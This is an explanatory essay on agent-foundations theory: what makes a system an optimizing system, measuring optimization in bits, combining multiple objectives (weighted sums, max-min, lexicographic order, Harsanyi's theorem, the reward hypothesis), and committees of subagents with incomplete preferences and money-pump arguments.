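# Optimizing systems with composite, renegotiated and reinterpreted goals

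## What is an optimizing system, and what is its target?

An optimizing system is one that tends toward a small set of states from a much larger set of starting states, and returns to its course when disturbed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a building crew turning materials into a house are both examples. The term belongs to agent foundations, the abstract study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. The term lets researchers discuss optimization without first deciding whether a mind is involved.

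In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds, at least approximately, the input that minimizes or maximizes a function. In engineering, optimizing a nail factory means raising its output relative to its costs. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) asked what connects these two older uses of the word and proposed a definition that later writers in the field have built on. Other definitions exist, but according to *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, no formal definition is generally accepted at present, though people tend to feel that they know an optimizing system when they see one.

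The usual examples of optimizing systems have a single, fixed target. But in much of what we would like to call optimization, the goal may have conflicting parts, belong to several parties, change during the work, or keep its wording while its meaning shifts. How well the definition covers these cases depends on what exactly a target is.

### Flint's definition

Flint's simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two. The program starts from a guess x and scores it with the function (x² − 2)², which is zero exactly when x² = 2. It then computes the slope of that function, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x to lower the score. If the guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the next value is 1.004. The program repeats these steps until the slope is almost zero, when x is very close to 1.41421.

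Suppose someone opens a debugger halfway through the run and overwrites x with 3. The slope is then 84, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate gradually falls back to the square root of two. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites an important variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong answer.

In the second example, Flint imagines a sealed chamber that contains a building crew, food and beds for them, light, a power source, construction materials, a blueprint, and suitable instructions and incentives. Left to itself, the chamber tends toward a state in which it contains a house that matches the blueprint. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the crew rebuilds them in the morning.

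Both cases have the same structure. The system moves toward a *target*, a small set of states that Flint calls the "target configuration set". The larger set of starting states from which it reaches the target is the *basin of attraction*. The system still reaches the target after a *perturbation*, an outside change to its state while it is running. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time under a fixed rule, such a target is called an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to it.

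A target may contain many states. A growing tree tends toward its full size, and if someone cuts off a branch, the tree will still become full-grown, though with a different shape. But the target must be small compared with the basin. This condition excludes the bottle cap, an example that the researcher Daniel Filan raised against earlier definitions. A cap keeps water inside a bottle, but the water stays where it already was, and a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in. Moving billiard balls fail to qualify as an optimizing system for a different reason. They come to rest, but if someone nudges one of them, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that receives a push likewise follows a new orbit.

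Every basin has an edge. If someone scrambled the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, there would be no crew left to repair anything. Flint says that a system pushed past its edge "dies". He takes the program's basin to be every number that x can hold, but the code he prints fails from some of them. It stops at once from zero, because the slope there is zero, and from any guess above about 22.4 each step overshoots by more than the last. Where the edge lies can also depend on how one states the target. A guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, so −1 lies in the basin if the target is any number whose square is two, but not if the target is the positive root.

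The chamber would eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only where the system tends up to some time T. Daniel C (2025), in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, adds a restriction from physics. The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different starting states of a whole closed system always lead to two different final states and can't converge on one. Part of the system, such as the timber and bricks, can converge if the disorder goes somewhere else, for instance into waste heat. A target like "the house matches the blueprint" therefore describes one part of the chamber and leaves the rest free to vary, and somebody has to choose which part the target covers.

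### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back down if someone moves it up the slope, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A capable robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will lift it over the barrier. The two systems differ in degree, and Flint accepts that the ball without the robot is also an optimizing system, though a weak one.

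*Duality* is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. The separation is easy for a robot that moves a vase. Such a system is usually robust to changes to the vase but not to changes to the robot, since one wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it. A tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree gathers. Flint concludes that the question "which part is the optimizer?" often has no answer, and that it is better to ask whether the whole is an optimizing system.

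The dimension that matters most for changing goals is *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change can make the system optimize toward a different target. Altering a few memory cells will make the robot move the vase to another corner of the room. Flipping one sign in the valley robot's code will make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparably small change will make a ball on its own roll to a new place. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic edit in all of its cells at once.

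These ideas are informal, and *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) proposes exact definitions for two of them. The setting is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A pattern of cells p is robust for a set P of board states, within a set C of surroundings, if the board eventually reaches a state in P whenever it starts with p in a surrounding from C. For example, the "eater" pattern absorbs the small travelling patterns that run into it and ends up alone on the board, so it is robust for that outcome across many surroundings. A pattern is retargetable for a collection of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal.

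Defined this way, robustness and retargetability may conflict, because the surroundings can contain something that makes the small change needed to retarget the system. A pattern that works as a computer, for example, can be retargeted by changing what is on its input tape, so it is not robust within surroundings that alter the tape. The 2021 work leaves open whether this is a general trade-off, but any system that takes instructions is exposed in the same way. A construction crew that will build from any blueprint, for instance, will build the wrong thing if it is given the wrong blueprint.

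### Optimization in bits

An older approach starts from the result and pays no attention to the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, supposes that one knows how an agent ranks the possible outcomes. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. This share is the chance of doing at least as well by picking at random. The measure is its negative logarithm to base two:

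optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a crew could build any of eight houses, which the client ranks from best to worst with no ties. If the crew builds the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses the same calculation as its illustration. The best house would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

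A ranking of outcomes can include ties. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) ranks the eight possible sequences of three coin flips by their number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, since only one of the eight sequences does that well. Two heads score 1 bit, since four of the eight have at least two heads. One head scores about 0.19 bits, since seven of the eight have at least one.

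Counting works when all outcomes are equally likely to begin with, but usually they are not. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits, but *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what would count as a million random tries. The usual remedy is to replace the count with the probability that a result this good would have occurred by default, with nothing optimizing for it. The figure then depends on what one takes as the default, as Altair acknowledges. A finished house is extremely unlikely if atoms are arranged at random, but hardly surprising once one knows that a crew and a blueprint were in the chamber.

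Flint and Yudkowsky therefore test for different things. If a shuffled deck happens to fall into perfect order, Yudkowsky's formula gives the result a high score, which he would treat as strong evidence, but not proof, that something arranged the cards. Flint would want to disturb the cards and see whether they returned to that order. However, because Yudkowsky's approach starts from a ranking, it gives a graded answer, whereas a target is either reached or not.

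### From a target to a ranking

A system whose goal is to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed it has reached. Its goal therefore gives a direction of improvement but no set of target states. Flint meets the same difficulty with a person who works to make money. He takes the target to be the states in which the person's bank balance is high, and then remarks that there is no upper bound, only a continuous gradient.

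A ranking of states handles both cases because it shows which of any two states is better without setting a place to stop. An ordinary target is a ranking with two levels, with the states in the target on top and all others below. In Altair's example, a rocket has to bring samples back to Earth from another planet. Nearly every state in which the samples are safely home ranks high, and nearly every other state is equally bad. A finer ranking can place the arrival of half the samples in between. Dovetail's *Optimization* therefore defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states.

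Despite this gain, a ranking makes it less clear than a target does what it means for the system to recover from a push. Recovery has to mean that the system keeps climbing the ranking. We also have to say where the ranking came from, since any behaviour counts as climbing under some ranking. Altair also requires the ranking to be complete, meaning that any two states can be compared. Otherwise, we could not tell whether to credit the system for moving between two states that the ranking doesn't compare.

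An *objective* is any rule that scores or ranks states or whole histories. A *utility function* is an objective that gives each outcome a number, and so measures how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when results are uncertain. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a crew can use a safe method, which produces a middling house, or a risky one, which is equally likely to produce the best house or the worst. If the best house is worth 10 and the worst 0, the risky method has an expected utility of 5. The safe method is then better if the middling house is worth 6, but worse if it is worth 4. The ranking of the three houses is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine which method is better.

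Yudkowsky's bits ignore this extra information. The second best of three outcomes scores about 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would distinguish these cases. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them, or doubling them, should not change the measure. One candidate met this requirement by measuring utilities relative to the worst outcome, but its score could then be pushed toward zero by adding a catastrophe with no chance of happening to the list of outcomes. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), reports evidence against the whole approach of deriving such a measure from utilities or rankings the way information theory derives information from probabilities.

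A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system will do in each situation it might face. "Replace any wall that has gone missing" is part of the crew's policy even if no wall ever goes missing. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. A design is not Pareto-optimal if another available design is cheaper and warmer, but if one design is cheaper and the other warmer, both may be Pareto-optimal.

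### The same target

Flint's full definition requires the system to keep its tendency "with respect to the same target configuration set despite perturbations". A review posted below Flint's essay calls this clause redundant, because a system that remains inside its basin after a disturbance will continue toward the target anyway. The point seems mathematically right, but this clause is where changing goals cause difficulty, since it requires the target to stay the same.

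The blueprint is a physical object in the chamber, so swapping it for another perturbs the system just as taking down a wall does. The crew would rebuild a missing wall, but after a swap it builds a different house, just as reliably. By the definition, the system has then left its basin, which Flint calls dying, even though work continues and the site is as orderly as before. Editing the 2 in the square-root program to a 3 while it runs would have the same effect. The concept of retargetability describes this change by comparing an optimizing system before it with another one after it, each with its own fixed target. That leaves open whether there is also a single system that was optimizing throughout. Measuring optimization in bits doesn't settle the question either, because the measure is also relative to one ranking, and a new ranking gives the same half-built house a new score.

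The crew can get into this sort of trouble without an intruder. Suppose that instead of a blueprint it has a written brief in which the clients ask for a house that is cheap, warm and quick to build. Thick insulation makes the house warmer, but it costs money and adds weeks to the work. Several designs are likely to be Pareto-optimal, and the brief gives no basis for choosing among them. One could define the target as the whole set of these designs, or as the single design that ranks highest under some weighting of the three demands.

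The crew might also have two clients who disagree. Of the eight houses the crew could build, one client ranks a certain design second and the other ranks it seventh. Building that design achieves 2 bits of optimization for the first client and about 0.19 for the second. There is no single figure for both clients until someone decides how to combine their rankings. If the crew obeys whichever client visited last, it might put up a wall and take it down again indefinitely, and an observer could not identify any state the site was tending toward.

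In the third case, the clients agree with each other but revise the brief halfway through. The crew has already roofed a single storey when the clients ask for two, so it takes the roof off. That is a step backward under the first brief but progress under the second. One might say that the target changed, or that it was always "whatever the current brief asks for" and the crew pursued it throughout.

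The last case is the hardest to see from outside because nobody changes the brief, which asks for a "finished" house. In the first month the crew takes this to mean that the walls and roof are up. By the sixth month everyone on the site takes it to include working heat and light. A house with walls and a roof but no wiring was therefore in the target in the first month but not in the sixth.

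## When can several objectives be treated as one?

A crew that has to build a house that is both cheap and warm has a *composite objective*, meaning one with two or more sub-objectives. The usual way to rank the possible designs is *scalarization*, which combines each design's scores on the sub-objectives into one number. If this always worked, a composite objective would need no special treatment, because the crew could aim for the designs with the highest number. Whether it works depends on the rule for combining the scores and on whether the crew may choose among designs at random.

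### Four rules for combining objectives

Suppose the crew can build one of three houses, each scored from 0 to 1 on cheapness and warmth. A shed scores (1, 0) because it costs almost nothing and is freezing. A lodge scores (0, 1), and a cottage scores (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal because switching from any of them to another lowers the score on one objective.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a shed scores 1 for cheapness and 0 for warmth, a lodge scores 0 for cheapness and 1 for warmth, and a cottage scores 0.4 for both. If cheapness has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, the shed gets w, the lodge gets 1 − w and the cottage gets 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the cottage never wins. On a graph of cheapness against warmth, the cottage lies below the straight line from the shed to the lodge. *Scalar reward is not enough*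 (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting favours an option in this position.

A *lexicographic order*, like alphabetical order, compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If cheapness comes first, it selects the shed, and would do so even if a perfectly warm house cost only a penny more. With a *constraint*, we require a minimum level of one objective and maximize the other. If warmth must be at least 0.3, the cheapest house that qualifies is the cottage.

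*Max-min* selects the option whose worst score is highest. The worst score is 0 for the shed and the lodge and 0.4 for the cottage, so max-min selects the cottage. *Chebyshev scalarization* generalizes this rule. It takes an ideal score for each objective, multiplies each shortfall from the ideal by a weight, and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for the shed and the lodge and 0.6 for the cottage, so this rule also selects the cottage.

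If the crew tosses a coin to choose between the shed and the lodge, the expected score is 0.5 on each objective, which beats the cottage on both. The cottage is then no longer Pareto-optimal if the clients care only about expected scores. But whichever house the crew builds will score 0 on either cheapness or warmth. Max-min therefore gives the coin toss 0.5 when applied to the expected scores, but 0 when applied to the finished house.

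Lotteries make the set of achievable expected utilities convex, because they make every point on the line between two options available. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use this to prove that if an agent may choose among policies by lottery at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the expected utilities (the Polytope Lemma). They also state the converse, but it can fail when a weight is zero. A crew that gives warmth no weight is indifferent between two equally cheap houses even if one is warmer, so it may choose the colder one, which is not Pareto-optimal.

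The lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist, but they may not identify a single policy. With equal weights, the shed, the lodge and every lottery between them tie at 0.5. If one client wants a cheap house and the other a warm one, the weighted sum gives no reason to choose by a fair coin toss rather than just build the shed.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There is also an argument that a group ought to use a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, building on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s. They showed that someone's preferences among lotteries can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

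- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries, though she may find them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: her preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

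Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set out. Each individual's preferences fit an expected utility function Uᵢ. The group's preferences also fit an expected utility function, U. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

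for some fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b. Nothing so far prevents a weight from being zero or negative. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, gives the version with positive weights, which replaces the third premise with a stronger one known as Strong Pareto. Under Strong Pareto, the group must also prefer A to B if nobody prefers B and at least one person prefers A.

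A fourth house shows why the premises force a weighted sum. Suppose one client's utility is the cheapness score, the other's is the warmth score, and a bungalow would score (0.5, 0.5). Both clients are indifferent between the bungalow and the coin toss between shed and lodge, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the shed and the lodge, so its utility for the bungalow must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the group's utility must be linear in the clients' utilities.

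Max-min must break one of the premises. If the group applies max-min to finished houses, it values the bungalow at 0.5 and the toss at 0, although both clients are indifferent between them. If the group applies max-min to expected utilities, it violates independence. The shed and the lodge both score 0, so independence requires them to remain tied when each is mixed half and half with the lodge. But the mix of shed and lodge scores 0.5, while mixing the lodge with itself just gives the lodge, which still scores 0.

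The theorem also applies to a single agent with several values. *A fungibility theorem* uses a related result to argue that a person should maximize the expectation of a linear aggregation of her values. The conclusion still holds approximately when the premises are slightly violated. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a certain amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

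Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights, though, and the weights mean little until someone fixes the scale of each utility function. Multiplying the second client's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but a group that gives the two clients equal weights will now nearly always side with her. Calling equal weights fair requires a way to compare the clients' gains and losses, which their preferences among lotteries don't provide.

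Harsanyi believed he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorems were hardly relevant to utilitarianism. The objection, as summarized in a comment under *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, is that even if overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Harsanyi has not connected those utilities with well-being. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a framework closer to other accounts of utilitarianism and argued that this answered at least one of Sen's major objections, though several questions of interpretation remained. For a crew that only needs a consistent rule for choosing houses, this dispute matters less than the theorem's premises. A group that thinks a coin toss is fairer than simply building one client's favourite has a reason to reject the independence premise for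 its own choices, even if each client accepts it for hers.

The theorem also assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If the parties disagree, fixed weights can fail. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend the theorem to parties who leave some options unranked by replacing the single weighting with a set of them.

### The Pareto-optimal set as the target

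A crew that can't justify any particular weights might take the whole Pareto-optimal set as its target. The crew then doesn't have to compare cheapness with warmth, and this target fits the definition of an optimizing system as long as the set is small. But the set grows with the number of objectives.

Take 1,000 random designs whose scores on different objectives are independent of one another, with no ties. With one objective, exactly one design is best. With two, sort the designs from cheapest to dearest. The design in place k is Pareto-optimal only if it is warmer than all the cheaper ones, and since any of the first k designs is equally likely to be the warmest, the chance is 1/k. The expected number of Pareto-optimal designs is therefore

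1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.49

If speed of construction is added as a third objective, the design in place k has to be Pareto-optimal for warmth and speed among the first k. By the previous step, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k designs are, so the chance that the design in place k is one of them is this sum divided by k. Adding up these chances for all 1,000 places gives an average of about 28.8 Pareto-optimal designs. The same step works for any further objective. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) derived such a recurrence in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* and showed that, for n designs and d objectives, the expected number of Pareto-optimal designs grows no faster than a constant times (ln n)^(d−1).

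We can convert these numbers to bits by treating the Pareto-optimal designs as the top level of a two-level ranking and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of their share.

| Objectives | Expected Pareto-optimal designs out of 1,000 | Bits for reaching the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 157 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 765 | 0.4 |

With ten objectives, a crew picking a design at random would land in the target set about three times in four. A larger pool of designs makes this less likely, because for a fixed number of objectives the target set grows more slowly than the pool. With three objectives and a million designs, the target set contains about 104 designs, and reaching it is worth 13.2 bits.

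Independence between the scores is a strong assumption. If warm houses also tend to be quick to build, fewer designs will be Pareto-optimal. But if a warmer design always costs more, all 1,000 are Pareto-optimal, and reaching the set takes no optimization. The Pareto-optimal set is therefore a useful target when there are few objectives or they mostly agree. Once it contains most of the designs, the system needs some further way of choosing among them before we can credit it with much optimization.

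### Is one reward number enough?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as it can, have argued over how much a single number can express. Reward is a number the program receives at each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a different claim, that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for example, has to learn to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. Silver and colleagues separated the two hypotheses in a footnote, but they also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

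Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums of objectives miss trade-offs in the concave parts of the Pareto front and can't reproduce a lexicographic order. They add that animals have several drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which act on different time scales. Silver and colleagues' claim about abilities could still be true, since a squirrel might become clever by pursuing a reward that captures its interests badly. Vamplew and colleagues agree that one reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation. They also accept that an agent might develop several internal rewards to help it maximize one external reward, but they think building them in is more practical.

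Another of their arguments for keeping objectives separate holds even when a weighted sum represents the present goal perfectly. If the clients change the weights, an agent that has learned the cost and warmth of each plan separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has only ever received the total has to learn again.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true. The four axioms of expected utility are enough to give every history a number, and the reward for each step can then be defined as the change in that number. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a *Markov reward*, the usual kind, depends only on the latest step. They added a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to guarantee a Markov reward. It requires, roughly, that adding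 the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event. Given their interpretation of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

The fifth axiom can fail even when no objectives conflict. Suppose the crew fits a door and then a window frame, each in oak or steel, and the clients only want them to match. If the reward for each part depends on that part alone, the two matching houses earn the same combined total as the two mismatched ones, because each pair of houses uses every part once. The matching houses therefore can't both earn more than both mismatched ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, and one of its counterexamples has this structure. Including the choice of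 door in the state solves the problem, because the reward for the window frame can then depend on both parts.

Constraints cause a deeper problem because they can make preferences violate independence. Suppose the crew wants the greatest expected warmth that keeps expected cost within budget. Plan A has warmth 5 and is exactly on budget. Plan B has warmth 9 but is $10,000 over, so the crew prefers A. Plan C has warmth 5 and is $10,000 under. A half-and-half mixture of A and C has an expected warmth of 5 and an expected cost $5,000 under budget. The same mixture of B and C has an expected warmth of 7 and an expected cost exactly on budget. The crew therefore prefers the mixture with B, even though it prefers A to B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constraints can also violate continuity.

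*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this point to biology. Having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into one number, and if their weights depend on context, one can include the context in the state. Drives that require a minimum do pose a problem for the hypothesis, because they behave like the crew's budget. This seems a better objection than the variety of animal drives, because it identifies which composite goals are hard to reduce to a single number.

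The crew's reversal depends on the budget applying to the average. If going over budget would bankrupt the clients, they would reject the mixture with B as firmly as they reject B itself, and independence could hold. Continuity would still fail, because they would not accept any chance of bankruptcy, however small, for extra warmth. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three axioms but not continuity have a lexicographic representation, which is a list of utilities in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequential decisions. If one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe lottery, and the preferences are otherwise well behaved, two numbers are enough to represent them. The agent first minimizes the probability of the disaster and then, among equally safe policies,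 maximizes ordinary reward.

In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent that puts avoiding risk before reward gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier, but takes it from another starting point where both routes carry the same risk. They show that optimal policies for objectives ranked this way keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case that constrained problems lose. The drawback is that the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward. Some methods relax this by letting the agent fall slightly short on the higher priority.

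Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, in which a single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the composite objective does, in the same environment. They proved that if any Markov reward passes this test, some weighted sum of the original rewards passes too. Lexicographic order, max-min, constraints, and rules that count how many objectives reach their thresholds therefore fail except in special cases. For example, max-min passes when one reward is always the lowest, because the objective then depends only on that reward.

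This result is consistent with the Polytope Lemma, by which every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, because the lemma doesn't cover how the other policies are ranked. If the crew applies max-min to expected scores and may use lotteries, its best policy is the fair coin toss, which is also among the best under equal weights. The two rules still disagree about worse policies, since max-min ranks the cottage above the shed and equal weights rank it below. Skalse and Abate argue that the full order matters because learning rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward has to rank the inferior ones correctly too. They show that a Markov reward can make any one given policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. How much a single number can express therefore depends partly on whether the goal is a best policy or a complete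 ranking.

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still supports a single reward, endorsing the view of Silver and colleagues, but offers little new argument for it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function, arguing that maximizing reward makes plans hard to interpret and break into parts. This objection would apply even if one number could represent every goal.

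Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses, and two functions with different numbers can express the same preferences. They also warn against combining goals by combining the behaviour that each would produce. A rat has one route that collects a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

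## What does a system optimize when its parts want different things?

A system can have several goals that nobody combines. Two clients may keep their separate wishes and agree only on a procedure, such as changing the plans when both consent or putting each change to a vote. Or they may have no procedure, and each adjusts whatever she controls. The goals then belong to the parts, and whether the system as a whole has a target depends on how the parts' choices interact.

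### Unanimous consent

Suppose two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above these two and John ranks it below them, so when the choice is between anchovy and one of the others, they keep whichever pizza they have. Together they have *incomplete preferences*, which means that for some pairs of options, they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

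This differs from indifference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests testing for the difference by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first once it holds $11, but someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. The friends have one too, because replacing mushroom with pepperoni doesn't settle the comparison with anchovy. If they were indifferent, anchovy would be exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equally good, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

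No single utility function can therefore describe the pair, but a set of functions can. For preferences over lotteries, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use the rule

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where U is a set of utility functions and E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. They proved that transitive preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. The possible prizes must also form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, as any finite list does. If the preferences are complete as well, one function is enough.

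The set U is not unique. Suppose a third friend joins whose utility for each pizza is the average of David's and John's. She never objects to a swap that the other two approve, so the group makes the same decisions as before. An observer who knew all the group's preferences couldn't tell how many members it had.

Under the same conditions, there is also a single function that scores one option above another whenever the group strictly prefers it. Adding the friends' utilities gives 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni. But the sum also ranks anchovy below pepperoni, a comparison the pair never made. Dubra and colleagues point out that one can't recover the original preferences from such a function.

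Wentworth had argued in an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?* (2019), that a committee of this kind is a better model of many systems than a single utility function. He assumed that when a system's preferences don't rank two options, it keeps whichever it already has. If a system has finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences, some committee that requires unanimous consent will behave the same way. Wentworth left open whether this result extends to uncertainty, though the theorem of Dubra and colleagues already covered lotteries with known probabilities.

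Suppose sausage is off the menu and offers of the other pizzas keep arriving at random. If the friends start with mushroom, they always end with pepperoni. If they start with anchovy, they keep it. If they start with cheese, they accept the first other topping offered, so they end with anchovy a third of the time and pepperoni otherwise, sometimes after switching to mushroom first.

If the target is the set of pepperoni and anchovy, the two friends behave like an optimizing system. They move to one of these pizzas from outside the set, and if a waiter replaces it with a cheese pizza, they return to one of the two. But if the waiter replaces pepperoni with anchovy, they keep the anchovy, so neither pizza is a target by itself. Reaching a set of two pizzas out of four counts as only 1 bit of optimization. If sausage returns to the menu, the friends end up with sausage from every starting point,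 which counts as 2.3 bits.

The committee stops at any Pareto-optimal option, so the set of options where it can stop grows with the number of members. With ten members, each judging by a different independent objective, a committee choosing among 1,000 designs would veto every move away from about three-quarters of them.

Where the committee stops also depends on its history. Wentworth describes this *path dependence* by adding hidden states. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two states that look the same from outside. In a financial market, the distribution of wealth among the traders is a hidden state. Traders in two markets with the same prices may trade differently because earlier trades enriched different people.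 The traders never agree to merely redistribute their wealth, since some of them would lose.

### Money pumps and contracts

One reason to think a rational agent needs complete preferences is that it might lose something if they have gaps. A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, but she also prefers the assistant one to the full one. A dean who charges $20 a swap can lead her from full to assistant, to associate, and back to full, at a total cost of $60.

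A candidate who foresees the whole series can stop partway, so Gustafsson also describes a version that works even on someone with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a fee. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post if it were offered, so she would accept the associate post to avoid it. Since she prefers the full professorship to the associate post even after the fee, she pays at once.

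A committee in which every member has a veto is safe from both versions. Each swap it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started.

Preferences that are incomplete but not cyclic allow a different sort of loss. Someone who owns the Fabergé egg might swap it for the wedding album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up a dollar short. Gustafsson acknowledges that this money pump doesn't force her to lose, because she could just as well keep the album. Wentworth's committee avoids the loss by refusing the first swap.

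Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule, under which an agent never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. The owner may swap the egg for the album, but may not then accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers and its own later choices. He concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk needless losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which writers often cite as showing this, does not concern losses.

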